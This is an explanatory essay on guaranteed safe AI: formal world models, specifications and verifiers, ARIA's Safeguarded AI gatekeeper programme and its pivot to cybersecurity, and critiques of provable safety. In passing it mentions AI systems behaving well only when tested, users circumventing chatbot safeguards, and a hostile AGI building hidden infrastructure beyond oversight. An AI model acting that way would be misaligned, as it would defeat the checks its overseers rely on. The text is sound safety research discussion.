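Examples help less with advice than with code. A programmer can look at [1, 3, 4] and decide whether that is what "remove duplicates" should return. But people usually ask for advice because they don't know what a good answer would be, and they may not find out for years.

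## The Safeguarded AI programme and guarantees for general AI

Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a mathematical model of what happens to the people who follow it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such models for AI systems in general, including systems more capable than people. Its 17 authors include Seshia, whose verified AI proposal it extends, and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex.

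### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows how far the AI meets the specification in that world model, ideally with a certificate that others can check.

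The world model and the specification correspond to E and Φ in Seshia's earlier scheme. A world model lets engineers state properties of outcomes, such as "nobody is injured", whereas without one they can verify only properties of inputs and outputs, such as local robustness.

In the formal definition, the AI is a policy π, a rule that chooses actions from past observations. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm, to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or bounds ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range, such as below one in a million.

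The model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainties have no known probability. For example, it might represent a pedestrian who may stop, walk on or run, without assigning a probability to each. The verifier must then prove the bound for the worst case.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing alone too weak for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. They grade the possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if somebody managed to build it:

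| Grade | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; assumptions hidden in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | trained black-box simulator | judges' intuitions | improvised tests |
| 2 | learned generator of causal models, compared with models people wrote | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written, for a few properties that are easy to formalise | randomised tests built from templates |
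| 4 | models proved consistent with the laws of physics | logic, with neural networks defining some human concepts | automated search for failures |
| 5 | none needed, because the specification covers every possible world | parts written by AI and audited by people | the same search, also using the AI's internal states |
| 6 | – | hand-written and comprehensive | sampling that would cover every case if it ran forever |
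| 7 | – | everything people might want, in every context | such sampling, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | – | – | the same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier of grade 8 or higher. But a good verifier can't compensate for a bad world model, because a flawless proof about a black-box simulator gives little assurance about anything the simulator gets wrong.

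The paper sketches eight applications, from translating C programs into Rust to stabilising the climate. Its critics have focused on DNA screening, in which an AI system must refuse a customer's order for a DNA sequence unless the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The specification also requires the system to accept sequences with beneficial uses, so it cannot meet the specification by refusing every order.

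### Defining harm

In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a definition of harm based on causal models. Every outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default value representing what one would normally expect. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and some other action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose an AI system recommends a treatment that leaves a patient at 0.6, when another would have left the patient at 0.9. The recommendation caused harm if the default is 0.7 but not if it is 0.5, even though a much better treatment was available. So the definition is exact, but people can still disagree about the default. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point and concede that applying it in a complex world model would be challenging.

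They also warn against using a substitute for harm that is easier to measure. The substitute may match people's judgements in ordinary situations but stop matching them once a capable system optimises for it. More capable systems therefore need more accurate specifications.

### Provable safety as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made the stronger claim, in *Provably safe systems*, that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their main reasons are that even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem, and that cheap, simple hardware can check its proofs, so people don't need to trust the system that wrote them.

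Tegmark and Omohundro would require proofs throughout society's infrastructure. If terrorists tried to make a virus with AI, the design software would reject designs without a safety proof, the data centre would not run uncertified programs, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would not operate. Chips would run only code that comes with a proof of compliance. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of this code not to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary, provable programs, while people kept control of the specifications.

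In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes outlawing AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The 2024 paper, which Tegmark and Omohundro also signed, is more cautious. It treats guaranteed safe AI as one part of a portfolio that includes testing, and notes that there may be other ways to get a guarantee.

### The gatekeeper plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, its original thesis, planned a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act only within limits it can prove. For an electricity grid, one of the suggested applications, the process would be roughly this:

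1. AI models help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as a limit on the probability of a harmful power cut. Experts audit both.
2. Further training turns a powerful AI model into a controller that is easier to verify.
3. Other AI models search for a proof that the controller stays within the limit.
4. A small program, itself formally verified, checks the proof.
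5. The controller runs alongside a monitor that compares incoming data with the model of the grid. A backup controller with stronger guarantees takes over when the system can't verify the main one's actions.

Mistakes by the AI models in steps 2 and 3 cause delays but don't reduce safety, because the checker rejects bad proofs. A mistake in step 1 can go undetected because the checker has nothing to compare that step's model with.

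Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The larger aim was a political agreement to use powerful AI only in this way. Rival developers and governments might find it rational to agree if people came to believe that gatekeepers could make superhuman AI safe within 15 years and meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

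### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

ARIA had reserved £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning parts, but cancelled the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway.

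Nora Ammann later took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million to an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

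ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for applications such as power grids. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that this assumption turned out to be false.

That is a good reason to change course. A gatekeeper protects a grid from the grid's own controller, but not from an attacker whose AI has no gatekeeper. A verified firewall, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration, would help against both the controller and the attacker. Software is also much easier to model than a power grid or a human body, and verified software from a US military research programme has already withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. However, the new goal is narrower, because a proof about a firewall limits what attackers can do through that firewall but guarantees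 nothing about the AI systems themselves.

Ammann expects AI to do most of the proving, so people would mainly have to trust the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. Part of the toolkit is therefore meant to help people find hidden assumptions and edge cases.

Most of the results so far are preparatory. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 projects on the mathematical theory, several now closed. One project is by Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, who both worked on Vehicle. Together the theory projects should produce a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. On the applied side, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

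The first cybersecurity call ran from May to July 2026. It offered up to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified software and up to £3 million for a team that attacks it, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. At the start of December, ARIA had not named the winners and was accepting further applications from builders, who will work in eight-week cycles. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA has not yet announced a deployed AI system with a proved limit on harm, the programme's original goal.

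### The world outside the proof

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), the best-known critique, objects chiefly that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. No one has proved that self-driving cars won't crash either, despite heavy investment and an obvious motive.

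The objection predates the programme, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an early version from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He doubted that provably safe AGI is feasible and pointed out that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physics changes. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro answers that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience. Other commenters object that nobody can calculate everyday events from the laws of physics, so engineers use simpler models that they fit to measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this in a footnote, noting that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells, which physics alone doesn't supply.

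Dickson's main example is DNA screening. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also lack starting data, since Google researchers took years to map a millionth of a human brain. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for contributions to their paper, more bluntly compares the request to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

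One commenter calls Dickson's objection a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose something much simpler, a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, the requirement concerns software that compares strings of letters, and engineers could plausibly prove it. But the objection does apply to the paper's screening example, which covers any sequence that someone could use to cause harm, including viruses nobody has seen.

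Proponents defend the broader version with conservative models, which don't have to predict what a person or a virus will do as long as they include everything it might do. This makes a proof more trustworthy but harder to obtain. It would also cause false alarms like those Seshia and colleagues feared in rush-hour traffic, because a conservative DNA screen would have to refuse many harmless sequences whose effects nobody understands.

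Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI system could only threaten humanity if it could make complicated plans that reliably work, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems only partly convincing, because such a system needs just one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a verifier has to cover every plan. The system's knowledge may also be spread through a network's weights in a form that no auditor can read.

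### How an error in the model changes the guarantee

Another reply is that the guarantee can account for the model's own uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues give a one-line example, which we can extend with a hypothetical grid controller that makes one decision a minute. The verifier proves that, in the model, the probability of harm over the whole period is at most δ. In any minute, the probability that the real grid departs from the model for the first time is at most ε.

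Over n minutes, the grid follows the model throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If every departure might cause harm, then

real probability of harm ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With δ at one in a million, the guarantee becomes:

| Chance of a model error per minute (ε) | Limit on harm over a day | Limit on harm over a year |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0015% | 0.52% |
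| 1 in a million | 0.14% | 41% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13% | almost 100% |

In the last two rows, a perfect proof with δ = 0 would not change any of the figures shown. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the model, and a better prover can't reduce that risk.

Engineers also have to estimate ε. To be 95% confident that it is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million minutes (5.7 years) of data without a single departure. The future would have to resemble those years, which is doubtful if attackers are looking for the model's mistakes.

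The formula is pessimistic because most departures from a model do no damage. Monitoring can also lower the limit. If the monitor catches 99% of departures in time and the backup is safe, an ε of one in a million effectively falls to one in 100 million, and the limit for a day drops from 0.14% to 0.0015%. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a short period and then verifying it again. This helps only if somebody corrects the model in between, because otherwise 365 daily guarantees add up to about the same risk as one for the whole year.

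They point out, fairly, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. Dickson would accept formal models as a source of rough estimates and objects mainly to the word "guarantee". The 2024 paper allows probabilistic limits and, in some cases, estimates of them. A limit that depends on an estimated ε is arguably an estimate too, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests.

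### Harm compared with doing nothing

Even a perfect world model would not determine what counts as harm. Dickson uses the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and a chatbot's developers can't know whether a user will post its answer online, put it in a speech or send it to a stranger.

Both versions of the ARIA thesis compare the AI's actions with inaction to make harm easier to specify. In the original version, a specification might limit the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. An AI controller is then not responsible for a power cut that a storm would have caused anyway, and engineers don't have to define an ideal outcome.

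A controller that never acts satisfies this comparison, so engineers need a separate requirement for performance, which the gatekeeper plan includes. Doing nothing can also be a very low standard. If a grid would fail within minutes without a controller, almost any injury from a power cut would have happened anyway, so a controller that caused avoidable power cuts would still meet the specification. The existing controller would be a more sensible baseline for a grid. For a chatbot that answers medical questions, the alternative might be a doctor, a web search or no help at all, and each choice gives a different definition of harm.

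ARIA's original criteria for applications avoid the hardest cases by favouring domains that scientists already understand, that are predictable in principle and that have an existing controller for comparison. Power grids and supply chains fit these criteria fairly well, but giving general advice does not.

### Tampering and people

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and checking every transistor would require access that makers are unlikely to grant. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of memory chips.

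Like Tegmark and Omohundro, they want to extend the proofs to the hardware, with sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys. This would make tampering harder, but the proof would then depend on a model of the sensor. Ammann's list of problems the programme still has to solve includes showing that a proof belongs to a particular system.

Side effects are harder still. A commenter on Dickson's essay asks how to prove that a program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of normal requests. The specification would have to describe every system the program might affect, including faults that nobody has found. Omohundro proposes building the other systems to be provably secure as well, which could work for databases but not for people, who can't be rebuilt to resist manipulation.

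### What faster proof search can solve

Dickson expected AI to help with writing proofs, which used to take much of the effort in formal verification. Omohundro reported in 2024 that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a person with a PhD by 2026. AI systems have made at least that much progress on proofs about software, as the VeriContest results show. ARIA appears to have been right to bet that proofs would become easy to produce even without a dedicated machine-learning team.

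Verification can also succeed in practice despite theoretical limits on proof search. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that some forms of self-verification are NP-complete. Checking a ReLU network is NP-complete too, yet the best verifiers solve most of the problems in the yearly verifier competition.

The prospects for AI help with writing world models are more mixed. The Kinaxis study of planning problems showed that Dickson's prediction that major help would come only with superintelligence was too pessimistic about drafting, though a model that runs can still be wrong. AI can propose more models, compare them and suggest which measurements would tell them apart. But somebody still has to take the measurements, and for a new virus or a rare grid failure the data may not exist.

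Faster proof search has little bearing on the other objections. It can usefully find an example where two definitions of harm conflict, but people have to choose between them. It also can't make anyone use a verified system. One commenter suggests that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden location, where no proof would constrain it. Omohundro agrees that this is a potentially huge problem. His long-term solution requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before then the most dangerous. Moving every system onto that infrastructure would take even broader agreement than the gatekeepers would have needed.
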